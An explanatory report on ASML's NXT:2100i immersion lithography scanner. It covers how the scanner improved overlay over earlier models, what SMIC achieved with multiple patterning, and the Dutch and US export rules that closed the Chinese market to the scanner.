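# The ASML NXT:2100i immersion scanner and its sale to China

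## What is the NXT:2100i, and why would a chipmaker without EUV want it?

The TWINSCAN NXT:2100i is a lithography scanner made by the Dutch company ASML. It prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). ASML's most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres and print much finer patterns, but export restrictions have kept ASML from shipping any to China. The best machine a Chinese chipmaker could hope to buy from ASML was therefore a top DUV model, and since September 2023 the NXT:2100i has also needed a Dutch export licence.

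ASML (2022) reported shipping the first NXT:2100i to an unnamed customer in the third quarter of 2022. According to ASML (2025), it remained the company's most advanced DUV scanner until 2024, when the company shipped the first NXT:2150i and booked the revenue from it. ASML still lists the 2100i in its catalogue.

### One wafer's path through the scanner

A modern chip is a stack of perhaps sixty patterned layers. To print a layer, the chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into the scanner. The scanner projects light through a mask (also called a reticle) that carries the pattern, and lenses shrink the image onto the film. The scanner then moves the wafer and prints the next copy, until copies cover the wafer.

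ASML's "dual-stage" scanners have two moving tables, so they can measure one wafer while another is under the lens. Raaijmakers (2021) described the sequence for the preceding model, the NXT:2050i. The scanner brings the wafer to a set temperature and clamps it to a table. A level sensor maps the height of the wafer's surface, which can vary by up to a thousand nanometres, so that the machine can keep it in focus later. An alignment sensor then locates marks on the wafer and compares them with reference marks on a plate beside it. The marks show the wafer's position and shape, which must both be measured because earlier processing and clamping stretch the silicon slightly.

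The two tables now swap places. Under the lens, sensors in the same reference plate detect the projected image of marks on the mask. The machine has already measured the wafer's position relative to the plate, so it can now calculate the mask's position relative to the wafer. A thin layer of purified water fills the gap between the last lens element and the wafer, hence the name "immersion". The exposure works like a photocopier, with the mask sliding through a band of light while the wafer moves in step beneath the lens. The scanner exposes one field after another in a zigzag across the wafer. ASML's recent models finish a wafer about every twelve seconds.

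### The 38-nanometre floor

A short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, sets the smallest feature that such a machine can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the narrowest line in a dense row of lines, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but water raises the limit to about 1.44. The coefficient k1 covers everything else a chipmaker can adjust, such as the angle at which light strikes the mask. ASML puts the physical lower limit of k1 at 0.25.

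In 2010 ASML's best immersion scanners had an aperture of 1.35 and printed 38 nm features, according to ASML (2010). The formula then gives k1 = 38 × 1.35 / 193, or about 0.27. At the limit of 0.25, the same light and lens would print 35.7 nm features, only about 2 nm smaller. ASML has not raised the aperture since. The immersion models from the NXT:1980 to the NXT:2100i all have the same 38 nm resolution in a single exposure. They differ in how accurately they place features and how many wafers they process per hour.

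### Multiple patterning

Chip engineers usually quote pitch, the width of one line plus the gap beside it. Lines 38 nm wide with equal gaps have a pitch of 76 nm. The tightest wiring on a "7 nm" chip has a pitch of around 40 nm (the "7 nm" is a generation name, not a measurement of anything on the chip). EUV can print such a layer in one exposure, but a chipmaker with only DUV has to build it up in several steps, which is called multiple patterning.

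One way to print finer lines without EUV is to split the pattern between two masks. The chipmaker prints and etches every other line, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. If the second exposure is misplaced, the gaps come out the wrong width. For example, if the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm off, each new line has a gap of 17 nm on one side and 23 nm on the other.

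The other common way is self-aligned double patterning. The chipmaker prints sacrificial lines at a pitch the scanner can print easily, coats their side walls with a thin film, and then removes the lines. This leaves two walls of film for each line, which halves the pitch without a second exposure. Repeating the process gives quadruple patterning. The film's thickness sets the spacing, so the process relies less on the scanner. But the walls are long and unbroken, so further masks have to cut them in the right places, and the vertical contacts to the layers above and below have to land on lines only about 20 nm wide. A contact that lands off-centre touches less metal, which raises its resistance, slows the chip and increases its power use.

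Both routes depend on overlay, the accuracy with which one printed layer lands on another. ASML (2015) presented the first NXT:1980Di as a response to "increasingly demanding multiple-patterning performance requirements". Speed also matters, because a layer that needs three exposures occupies the scanner three times. A machine that can expose 295 wafers an hour completes such a layer on fewer than 100 wafers an hour. Companies with EUV can avoid these repeated exposures. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing multiple patterning with "more cost-effective single-exposure EUV", Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese chipmakers can't make that switch, so they would want a newer DUV machine for its better overlay and because it exposes more wafers per hour.

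### Three ways to measure overlay

ASML quotes overlay in nanometres, lower being better, but the figure depends heavily on how the company measures it.

*Single-machine overlay*, which ASML also calls dedicated chuck overlay, applies when the same scanner and wafer table print both layers. In ASML's test, the scanner prints a grid of 49 marks in an exposure field, prints the next layer on top, and measures the offset between each pair of marks. Fixed errors in the lens or table affect both layers equally and cancel out, so this tends to be the most flattering figure.

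*Matched-machine overlay* applies when two different scanners print the two layers, so the errors particular to each machine no longer cancel. Good matching lets a large factory send each wafer to whichever scanner is free, instead of holding it for the one that printed the previous layer.

*On-product overlay* is measured on real chip wafers. It includes the distortions that etching, heating and film deposition add between exposures, which makes it the best guide to how many chips will work. It also depends on the customer's process, so buying the machine does not guarantee a particular figure.

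Some of the 2100i's improvements would be wasted on a Chinese buyer. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* presents a new device for correcting lens distortion largely as a way to align DUV layers with EUV layers, which a factory without EUV doesn't need to do. But ASML also claims better single-machine and matched-machine overlay, which would help any factory that relies on multiple patterning.

### What China has made without EUV

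Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, has taken multiple patterning furthest. It was shipping 7 nm-class chips by 2022. In 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, surprised the industry with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose Kirin 9000s processor SMIC made on its second-generation 7 nm process, N+2. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* called N+2 the most advanced logic process without EUV that the firm had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry. Huawei's next two phone processors also used N+2.

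Its successor, N+3, arrived in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030 in the Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from physical measurements and found it still well short of the 5 nm processes of Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The most detailed public account comes from a laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis, where STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, sliced a Kirin 9030 open and measured it under an electron microscope. Their pitches line up closely with the arithmetic above:

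| Part of the chip | Pitch | Patterning that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle wiring layers (M4 to M6) | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |
| Wiring layer M2 | 40 nm | Double |
| Wiring layer M1 | 38 nm | Double |
| Lowest wiring layer (M0) | 32.5 nm | Quadruple |
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple |

M1's pitch is exactly half of 76 nm. M0's pitch is smaller than one halving could produce even at the physical limit, so SMIC had to halve twice. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes this as exposing single layers up to four times, which is slightly imprecise because the fourfold density can come from one exposure and two rounds of side walls, with extra exposures for the cuts.

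SMIC fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre this way, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm-class process that does use EUV. The comparison overstates SMIC's capability, because N6 reaches its density with wiring relaxed enough for double patterning and is several generations old. STEEL Team and colleagues also found that Apple's low-power phone core outperforms Huawei's fastest core by 20% on integer work while drawing 1 watt against 4.5. They attribute the gap partly to the process and partly to Huawei's designs.

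Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, is poor evidence of what SMIC can do, because many of its processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei introduced in March 2026, is better evidence, because Epoch AI, a research group, says SMIC makes it on N+3. Its two processor dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used smaller dies to improve yield, the share of dies that work. A rough calculation supports this. SemiAnalysis has estimated the defect density of SMIC's 7 nm production at about 0.14, roughly double that of TSMC's comparable lines. If that means defects per square centimetre, and defects fall at random, about 39% of the larger dies would have no defects, compared with 57% of the smaller ones.

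Even so, the supply of high-bandwidth memory probably limits Huawei's AI chip production more than lithography does at the moment. Epoch AI takes this view, and estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Better scanners would matter more once the memory shortage eases.

Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro of September 2026, fits more transistors into the same area by stacking one die on another. Huawei claims 55% more transistors per square millimetre at the same process node (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). Stacking adds density without finer printing, so little can be inferred from the gain about SMIC's lithography. Photographs of the two dies appeared at the end of September, and an online commentator assigned the logic die to N+3 and the memory die to N+2 (凤凰网, 2026, *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝*).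 This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Kirin 9030.

None of this work identifies the scanners, and there is no public evidence that SMIC used an NXT:2100i for any of these chips. Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that SMIC had used ASML technology, along with American equipment, to make the Mate 60 Pro's processor, but the report gives no model number for the ASML equipment. An anonymous repost of a news article on the forum Campfyre credits SMIC with NXT:2000i machines, but this is weak evidence at best. Taking the chips apart is unlikely to reveal the model, since every immersion model from the NXT:1980 to the NXT:2100i has the same resolution and a 32.5 nm pitch is compatible with any of them. STEEL Team and colleagues would not even assign particular layers to DUV or EUV light from their cross-sections alone.

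## What did it improve over earlier models?

The NXT:2100i aligns layers slightly more accurately than its predecessor, the NXT:2050i, and runs at the same speed. Most of the figures below come from two investor slide decks. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, listed the planned machine in *Technology Strategy to Drive Moore's Law into Next Decade* (2021). Herman Boom, who ran the DUV business, gave figures for the finished one in *DUV 產品和商業機會* (2024) ("DUV products and business opportunity"). The single-machine figures for the 2000i and 2050i come from Raaijmakers, and the one for the 2100i comes from ASML.

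| Model | Single-machine overlay | Matched-machine overlay | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Fi | no figure found | 2.5 nm | 330 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | 2.0 nm | 275 |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | 1.5 nm | 295 |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | 295 |
| NXT:2150i | no figure found | 1.0 nm | 310 |

The 2100i improved single-machine overlay by up to 10% and matched-machine overlay by 13%. This was the smallest step in the series. ASML had cut matched-machine overlay by 25% between the 2000i and the 2050i, and cut it by another 23% with the 2150i. The 2050i and 2150i were also faster than their predecessors. The main new feature of the 2150i is a diamond wafer table, whose coating keeps overlay stable without regular maintenance.

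Despite its lower number, the 1980Fi dates from 2023, a year after the 2100i. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* recommends it for "mid-critical" layers, which are just above the most sensitive transistor layers.

All these overlay figures are specifications, and a machine can do better than its specification. Van den Brink reported that 2050i machines in customers' factories were achieving about 0.8 nm on a single machine and 1.2 nm between machines, which met the 2100i's specification a year before ASML shipped the first 2100i. A good 2050i may therefore match a 2100i that only just meets its specification, so the models can only be compared fairly by their specifications.

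### Why ASML also claims 20%

ASML claims a larger improvement on real chip wafers. When it announced the first shipment, it said the 2100i improved on-product overlay by over 20%, but a footnote limited this to "a typical logic application". The announcement gave no test data.

The larger number is probably due to several new features that correct errors barely present in the two machine tests. Test wafers have clean alignment marks and little warping, so better ways of reading damaged marks or mapping warped wafers hardly change the result. Processing can damage the marks and warp the wafer, so these features have more to correct on product wafers.

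The gain probably varies from chip to chip. For DRAM, the main working memory in computers, Boom put on-product overlay at 1.7 nm or better on the 2100i and 1.5 nm or better on the 2150i. That is a 12% improvement, while ASML advertises 15% for the newer machine. Rounding may explain the difference, or ASML may have used a different chip.

### The lens manipulator

The biggest hardware change is a new device in the lens, which ASML developed with its German lens supplier, ZEISS. The device addresses distortion of the printed pattern, which Middleton (2023) explains in *Overachieving with overlay control*, an article for ASML's website. Even very smooth lenses have tiny imperfections that distort the pattern, and the distortion changes during use because the light heats some parts of the optics more than others. If the distortion changes between one layer and the next, the layers no longer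 line up.

The remedy is to distort the image deliberately in the opposite direction. Scanners did this before the 2100i, but only for fairly simple distortions. The scanner exposes each field through a slit of light 26 mm long, and engineers describe the error along the slit as a polynomial:

shift(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + …

Here x is the position along the slit, and the shift is how far the pattern lands from where it should. The first term moves the whole image, the second stretches it, and the higher terms describe increasingly fine ripples. Earlier high-end scanners could correct terms up to x³, while the new manipulator can correct them up to at least x⁹. A cubic curve can change direction at most twice and a ninth-order curve up to eight times, so the new scanner can cancel ripples that earlier models could not.

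To make finer corrections, the scanner needs a more detailed map of the errors. Its software divides the measured wafer into a grid and records the error in each cell. According to Middleton, the new grid is four times denser, which would make each cell half as wide if ASML refined both directions equally. The denser grid also produces four times as much data, so the engineers had to speed up the calculations to keep pace with printing.

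The measurements can come from the scanner's own sensors, a separate inspection machine, or another scanner. Every scanner distorts the image in its own way, and the machine printing the second layer can adjust its lens to match the distortion of the machine that printed the first.

ASML tested a prototype of the manipulator in two ways. In one test, engineers used it to introduce specific errors into a pattern and then measured the printed wafer. The errors were within 10% of the intended size, so a 0.5 nm distortion was accurate to better than 0.1 nm. In the other, the system printed two layers, measured the mismatch between them and corrected for it. The mismatch fell from about 0.65 nm to about 0.3 nm.

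These are good results, but they are ASML's own, and they show how well the manipulator corrects the errors it is designed for. They are weak evidence of total overlay on a production wafer, which has many other sources of error.

### Twelve colours and more marks

The alignment marks on a wafer are small gratings, and the scanner works out their position from the light they send back. Processing can leave a mark lopsided or cover it with an uneven film, which makes the mark appear slightly out of place. The size of this false shift depends on the colour of the light.

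The 2100i measures each alignment mark in 12 colours instead of four, which gives it more chances to find colours that are only slightly affected by damage to the mark. ASML said that 12-colour alignment, combined with better scanner modelling and alignment software, reduced the variation in overlay from wafer to wafer by over 20%. It is unclear how much of that reduction came from the extra colours.

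Chipmakers can get 12-colour alignment without a 2100i. ASML describes the 2050i's alignment sensor as upgradable to 12 colours. Several customers had also made the feature standard for their leading chips by October 2022, when ASML had only just shipped the first 2100i, so they must have been using it mainly on older machines.

The 2100i also measures more marks on each wafer, so it can determine more accurately how the silicon has stretched. The number of marks had already risen from 28 on the 2000i to 55 on the 2050i, and Boom lists 65 for the 2150i.

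### Mask temperature and the image sensor

A mask absorbs some of the light passing through it, warms up and expands. Mask glass grows by roughly half a millionth of its width per degree Celsius. A mask 0.1 °C warmer than expected would therefore move the edges of a 26 mm field by about two-thirds of a nanometre relative to its centre. The 2100i improved matched-machine overlay by 0.2 nm, less than a third of that shift.

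When a mask expands uniformly, a scanner can compensate by adjusting the magnification if the mask's temperature is known. Uneven warming is harder to correct. The 2100i keeps waiting masks in an internal store that quickly brings them to a controlled temperature, which reduces variation when the scanner switches masks. ASML also updated the software that predicts how a mask will distort as it heats up during exposure.

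The last major change is a new image sensor, which locates the mask and measures the lens's optical errors. ASML says the new sensor improves both measurements. This also helps the lens manipulator, which can only cancel distortions that the scanner has measured accurately.

### Is it any faster?

The 2100i is no faster than the 2050i. ASML's *Annual Report 2022* gives the 2100i's productivity as 295 wafers per hour, the same rate that ASML lists for the 2050i. Van den Brink's slides had listed 295 as the planned rate a year before the launch, and Boom's slides still gave that number in 2024.

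Measuring marks takes time, so ASML had to measure more efficiently to keep the scanner's speed constant. When it raised throughput from 275 to 295 wafers per hour for the 2050i, the shorter cycle left time to measure only 20 marks, down from 28. Its engineers raised that to 55 by scanning faster and taking a better route between the marks. The 2100i measures more marks and colours without slowing down, partly because it measures all 12 colours in parallel.

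In a 2021 talk reported by Raaijmakers, ASML engineer Bart Paarhuis said that "increasing throughput is quite easy" because the company can shorten the time for temperature conditioning or sensor measurements. He said this makes overlay and focus worse, and that customers weren't interested in trading accuracy for speed in the top models.

The 1980Fi exposes 330 wafers per hour, 12% more than the 2100i, but its matched-machine overlay is almost twice as large, at 2.5 nm. On a layer that needs three exposures, it could complete 110 wafers an hour, compared with 98 for the 2100i. A chipmaker that cared mainly about volume and could tolerate the larger overlay would have little reason to choose the 2100i.

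None of these machines keeps up its rated speed all day. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* reports a record of 4,600 wafers in a day, about 70% of the maximum at its rated speed of 275 per hour. Van den Brink reported that a 2050i reached 5,000 wafers a day within 18 days of installation, about 71% of its rated maximum. Changing batches and servicing the machine take up some of the remaining time.

### What the better overlay is worth

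Suppose a chipmaker splits a dense layer between two masks and aligns both exposures to the same earlier layer. Each exposure lands within 1.5 nm of its target, the 2050i's matched-machine figure. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 nm

With the 2100i's 1.3 nm overlay, a line would be about 1.8 nm off-center between its neighbors, compared with about 2.1 nm on the 2050i. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide, the gaps on either side of that line would be about 18.2 and 21.8 nm with the 2100i, and about 17.9 and 22.1 nm with the 2050i.

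The result depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. Errors that both exposures share partly cancel, which makes the difference smaller. In the worst case, both exposures miss by the full amount in opposite directions, and the totals are 3.0 nm and 2.6 nm.

The same calculation for other arrangements gives:

| How the chipmaker prints the layers | Error of each exposure | Difference between the two |
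|---|---|---|
| Different 1980Fi machines | 2.5 nm | 3.5 nm |
| Different 2050i machines | 1.5 nm | 2.1 nm |
| Different 2100i machines | 1.3 nm | 1.8 nm |
| One 2050i, same wafer table | 1.0 nm | 1.4 nm |
| One 2100i, same wafer table | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm |

Moving from the 1980Fi to the 2100i removes about 1.7 nm of error, while moving from the 2050i removes only 0.3 nm. A chipmaker can reduce error more by using the same 2050i for all of a wafer's exposures than by spreading them across several 2100i machines, but keeping each wafer on one machine makes scheduling less flexible.

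Adding errors in this way also helps explain why a manipulator that halved a lens mismatch improved the specification by so little. Suppose lens mismatch contributed 0.65 nm to the 2050i's 1.5 nm, independently of the other errors. Cutting it to 0.3 nm would lower the total only to about 1.4 nm, so other improvements would have to account for the rest of the reduction to 1.3 nm. This is a rough illustration, because ASML's prototype test may not represent the typical mismatch between two machines.

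### What a factory without EUV gains

A factory without EUV can use most of the new features. Reading damaged marks more reliably and keeping masks at a steady temperature help on any processed wafer. The manipulator can match one DUV scanner to another and correct distortions from etching or film deposition. The 10% and 13% improvements concern only DUV machines.

Better matching between DUV and EUV machines does not help a factory that has no EUV machines. EUV scanners focus light with mirrors instead of lenses and distort the image differently. When a chipmaker prints one layer with EUV and the next with DUV, this difference adds to the overlay error. A factory that prints every layer on similar DUV machines largely avoids the problem, because the distortions the machines share appear in every layer and cancel out.

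ASML put a lot of effort into this matching because the 2100i's likely customers use EUV for the finest layers of their chips. It recommended the 2100i for critical immersion layers on chips of the "sub 3 nm" generations. Boom gives a DUV-to-EUV matching figure of 1.7 nm for the 2100i and 1.5 nm for the 2150i. The product pages for the 2000i and 2050i both list 2.5 nm, but that is an on-product figure and may not be comparable.

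Paarhuis said in 2021 that logic manufacturers wanted better DUV-to-EUV matching, while memory makers wanted better overlay between successive layers printed on the same DUV scanner. The memory makers' request was closer to the needs of a Chinese factory. The 2100i improved same-scanner overlay by 0.1 nm, from 1.0 nm to 0.9 nm.

It is harder to know how much of the 20% on-product improvement a Chinese buyer would get. ASML's "typical logic application" may have included a layer printed with EUV, in which case part of the gain came from DUV-to-EUV matching. The 10% and 13% figures are a safer guide, although better mark reading and mask control could give the buyer a larger gain on its own wafers.

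## How did export rules close the Chinese market to it?

ASML could export the NXT:2100i to China without a Dutch licence for about a year after shipping the first one. The Netherlands began requiring a licence on 1 September 2023, and Chinese customers soon expected to get no more machines after the end of that year. The rules now also cover older scanners, and the US Congress is considering a bill that would extend them to every immersion model.

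| Rule | Immersion scanners affected | Chinese fabs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch licence, September 2023 | NXT:2000i and later | All |
| US licence, October 2023 | NXT:1970i and 1980i | A limited number of advanced fabs |
| Dutch licence, September 2024 | NXT:1970i and 1980i | All |
| US MATCH Act (proposed) | All | All except existing foreign-owned fabs |

### The Dutch threshold

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would control exports of the "most advanced" immersion scanners, but did not define the phrase. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML took this to mean the NXT:2000i and all later models. The company expected no material effect on its finances, partly because customers making older chip types could manage with less advanced scanners.

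The definition came on 30 June, in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) (Staatscourant is the Dutch government gazette). The regulation forbids anyone to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. A scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer is on the list if it meets two conditions:

- its resolution is 45 nm or less, and
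- its dedicated chuck overlay, or single-machine overlay, is 1.50 nm or less.

The regulation calculates resolution with k1 fixed at 0.25, so the result depends only on the light and the lens. ASML's immersion scanners have a calculated resolution of about 36 nm, while even a perfect dry scanner using the same light could not get below 48 nm. No dry scanner therefore meets the first condition, and the second separates the newer immersion scanners from the older ones.

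The rule covers both the 2100i, whose 0.9 nm overlay is well inside the limit, and the 2000i, whose 1.4 nm overlay is only just inside it. ASML had therefore guessed the dividing line correctly. The rule also covers specially designed parts, software and the technology needed to use the machines.

The regulation does not mention China. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the measure "country-neutral" and justifies it on the grounds that advanced chips can contribute to military applications. Exporters have to name the end user so that officials can judge the risk before the machine leaves. Officials expected 24 applications at first and 20 a year after that, for all the listed equipment.

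Few people expected the Dutch government to apply the policy neutrally. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* called it "no secret" that the government would probably refuse applications to export to Chinese customers.

### Why January 2024 mattered

ASML obtained permission to ship some machines during the rest of 2023. But Sterling (2024) reports in *ASML shares dip after Netherlands revokes licence for some China exports* that Chinese customers had been advised not to expect licences for the 2050i or 2100i from 1 January 2024.

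The regulation neither bans sales to China nor mentions a January date. Only the expected licensing policy changed, so the government could approve a 2100i for China without amending the regulation. Some news reports nevertheless treated 1 January as the start of a ban. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence*, for example, cited the Dutch broadcaster NOS as saying that a formal ban took effect that day.

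### The US rule of October 2023

The United States already claimed authority over foreign-made products with enough American content, but ASML's scanners contained too little to qualify. Bits&Chips reported in mid-2023, citing Reuters, that Washington planned to lower the required percentage so that it could restrict sales of ASML's older DUV models, which fell below the Dutch threshold.

The US published the new rules on 17 October 2023. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), they restricted "certain mid critical DUV immersion lithography systems" at a limited number of advanced factories. ASML then had to seek US licences for these systems, the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

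The Dutch rule depended only on the machine, while the US rule also depended on where the machine was going. A Chinese factory making older chips could still buy a 1980i freely, but one making advanced chips might not be able to. For advanced chipmakers, the US rule restricted the obvious substitute for the 2100i just as the 2100i itself was becoming unavailable.

### The partial revocation

On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had recently "partially revoked" a licence to ship 2050i and 2100i systems in 2023. The company said this affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change its results for 2023.

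According to ASML, the Dutch government withdrew part of one licence before the announcement, though people often describe this as the Netherlands revoking ASML's licences in January 2024. The government issued no licences for these machines before the requirement began on 1 September 2023, so the partial revocation must have happened in the last four months of that year.

The claim that Washington was behind it comes from Bloomberg Law's *US Pushed Netherlands to Stop ASML China-Bound Chip Machines* (2024), published the next day. Its unnamed sources said US officials had asked ASML to halt scheduled shipments of some machines immediately, and that ASML cancelled them weeks before the January cutoff. The Japan Times carried the same report and DutchNews.nl cited Bloomberg for the US pressure, so neither independently confirms the claim.

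ASML reported a decision by the Dutch government, while the sources described an American request to the company. Both accounts could easily be true, but the order of events is unclear. ASML mentioned recent talks with the US government, but said only that they had clarified the scope of the American rules.

Bloomberg Law also reported that ASML had licences to ship "three top-of-the-line" DUV machines to Chinese firms until January. The phrase most naturally means three individual scanners, but the sources may have meant the three models then above the Dutch threshold (the 2000i, 2050i and 2100i).

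Sterling wrote that the number of scanners affected was unclear, and "three" is not a safe count of either the licensed scanners or the cancelled ones. DutchNews.nl gives a price of €80–90 million each, so three would have cost at most €270 million, about 4% of the sales ASML expected that quarter. Losing those sales would fit ASML's statement that the effect was not material, but so would losing more, if ASML could sell the machines to someone else.

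### What the governments said

China's foreign ministry protested, urging the Dutch to abide by the law and to avoid upsetting business or markets in either country. The Dutch foreign ministry replied only that it reviews applications case by case, Sterling reported.

A Dutch member of parliament, Zeedijk, then asked the trade minister whether the government had revoked several licences, what had changed since it granted them, and whether the Americans had requested the move or promised anything in return. The minister, Van Leeuwen, replied on 5 February in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024). He would not discuss individual licences or talks with allies, but he said that the government could revise an earlier assessment and that it had granted "a few" licences for exporting advanced chipmaking equipment to China. One licence can cover several shipments,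 so the number of machines cannot be worked out from this reply either.

The regulation allows the minister to withdraw a licence if the exporter supplied false information or broke its conditions, or if foreign and security policy calls for it. Policy seems the most likely ground, since there is no sign that ASML did anything wrong. But ASML's announcement and the minister's answers don't give the legal ground, the date, the customers or the number of machines.

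### The older scanners come under Dutch control

In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own export rule to the scanners that the US had restricted a year earlier. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added machines with a single-machine overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, which brought the 1970i and 1980i under the rule from 7 September. Licences already granted for newer machines remained valid.

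In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), trade minister Reinette Klever said she had changed the rules "for reasons of security", because technological advances had made these exports riskier. By contrast, ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called the new rule "a technical change" with no expected effect on the company's finances. ASML would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to ship the two models.

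Officials expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year afterwards, which suggests a modest change. But the Dutch requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, so ASML now needs a licence even to send a 1980i to a Chinese factory that makes older types of chip. The government stressed that this was not an export ban and that it would judge each case separately.

ASML linked the switch to a provision of the US export regulations. This implies that the US drops its own licence requirement when the exporting country adopts one for the same machine. The bill now before Congress includes the same arrangement.

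### What the MATCH Act would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version on 13 April, with Republican and Democratic cosponsors.

Both versions of the bill cover all DUV immersion scanners. The House text adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so the difference between a 1980i and a 2100i would not matter. The US would require a licence to send such a machine anywhere in China and would refuse to grant it. The bill makes an exception for factories that already exist when it becomes law and remain foreign-owned and foreign-operated, so it would not ban quite all immersion sales to China.

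The bill would give US officials 150 days to persuade the Netherlands and other supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on the foreign machines. Under the Senate version, officials would first have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm US national security.

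The Commerce Department could control sales of a Dutch scanner by claiming authority over the machine itself or by restricting the use of essential components. The bill covers equipment with any American content. It also covers equipment containing chips that were presumably designed or made with US technology, and a modern scanner very likely contains such chips.

As introduced, both versions would also have stopped ASML from servicing scanners in Chinese-owned advanced factories. They defined servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Sponsors later weakened the House bill but kept its countrywide restriction on immersion scanners, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. By November only the Senate version would cut off servicing, according to *Lithography War* (2026), a blog post by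 the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein.

The bill would change servicing of the 2100i more than sales. Chinese customers are already unlikely to get a licence to buy one, but a service ban would affect any 2100i now running in a Chinese-owned advanced factory.

### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not law as of 4 December 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved it. @lithos_graphein wrote in late November that the measure was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which gives it a better chance of passing than most standalone bills. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,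 2026). The two chambers still have to agree on a single text.

### The argument over the bill

The bill's sponsors argue that the present rules leave gaps. Congressman Michael Baumgartner says the bill would close them and strengthen national security (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). The bill names SMIC and Huawei among the companies trying to make advanced chips that matter to the Chinese military. There is also a commercial motive. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that sales by foreign suppliers can put American equipment makers at a disadvantage.

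The technical case for dropping the overlay threshold is fairly strong. The 1980i has the same resolution as the 2100i, so it could also print the patterns found in SMIC's most advanced chips. Its worse overlay probably makes those chips more expensive and lowers the share that work, but a factory could still produce them. A rule that blocks the 2100i but allows the 1980i therefore slows a factory like SMIC's without stopping it.

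ASML's main objection to the wider ban proposed in the bill is that it would speed up China's development of competing machines, as its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, since the ban would put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

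The argument could still be right. Chinese toolmakers already have strong reasons to develop immersion scanners, but a Chinese factory has little reason to risk its production on an unproven one while it can buy ASML's. A ban would give the local toolmakers customers. The bill would partly offset this by also cutting off Chinese toolmakers from American and allied parts and technology.

The effect and urgency of a ban depend on how close China is to making a good scanner of its own. Zhang quotes a Chinese industry expert, Xiang Ligang, who expects domestic lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If he is right, a ban would hold Chinese factories back for only a few years. @lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, thinks even 2030 is far too early for China to make comparable immersion scanners. In that case, a ban on new sales might hold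 the factories back for much longer, but it would also be less urgent.

The same engineer's main worry is the service ban. By the post's estimate, China has about 350 advanced immersion scanners. If ASML had to stop servicing them, local companies could take over the work, study the parts and gain access to machine data that even the factories using the scanners cannot see, which would help them build their own scanners. This danger seems plausible, but losing ASML's support would also damage production, and there is little public evidence on how quickly Chinese engineers could replace that support.

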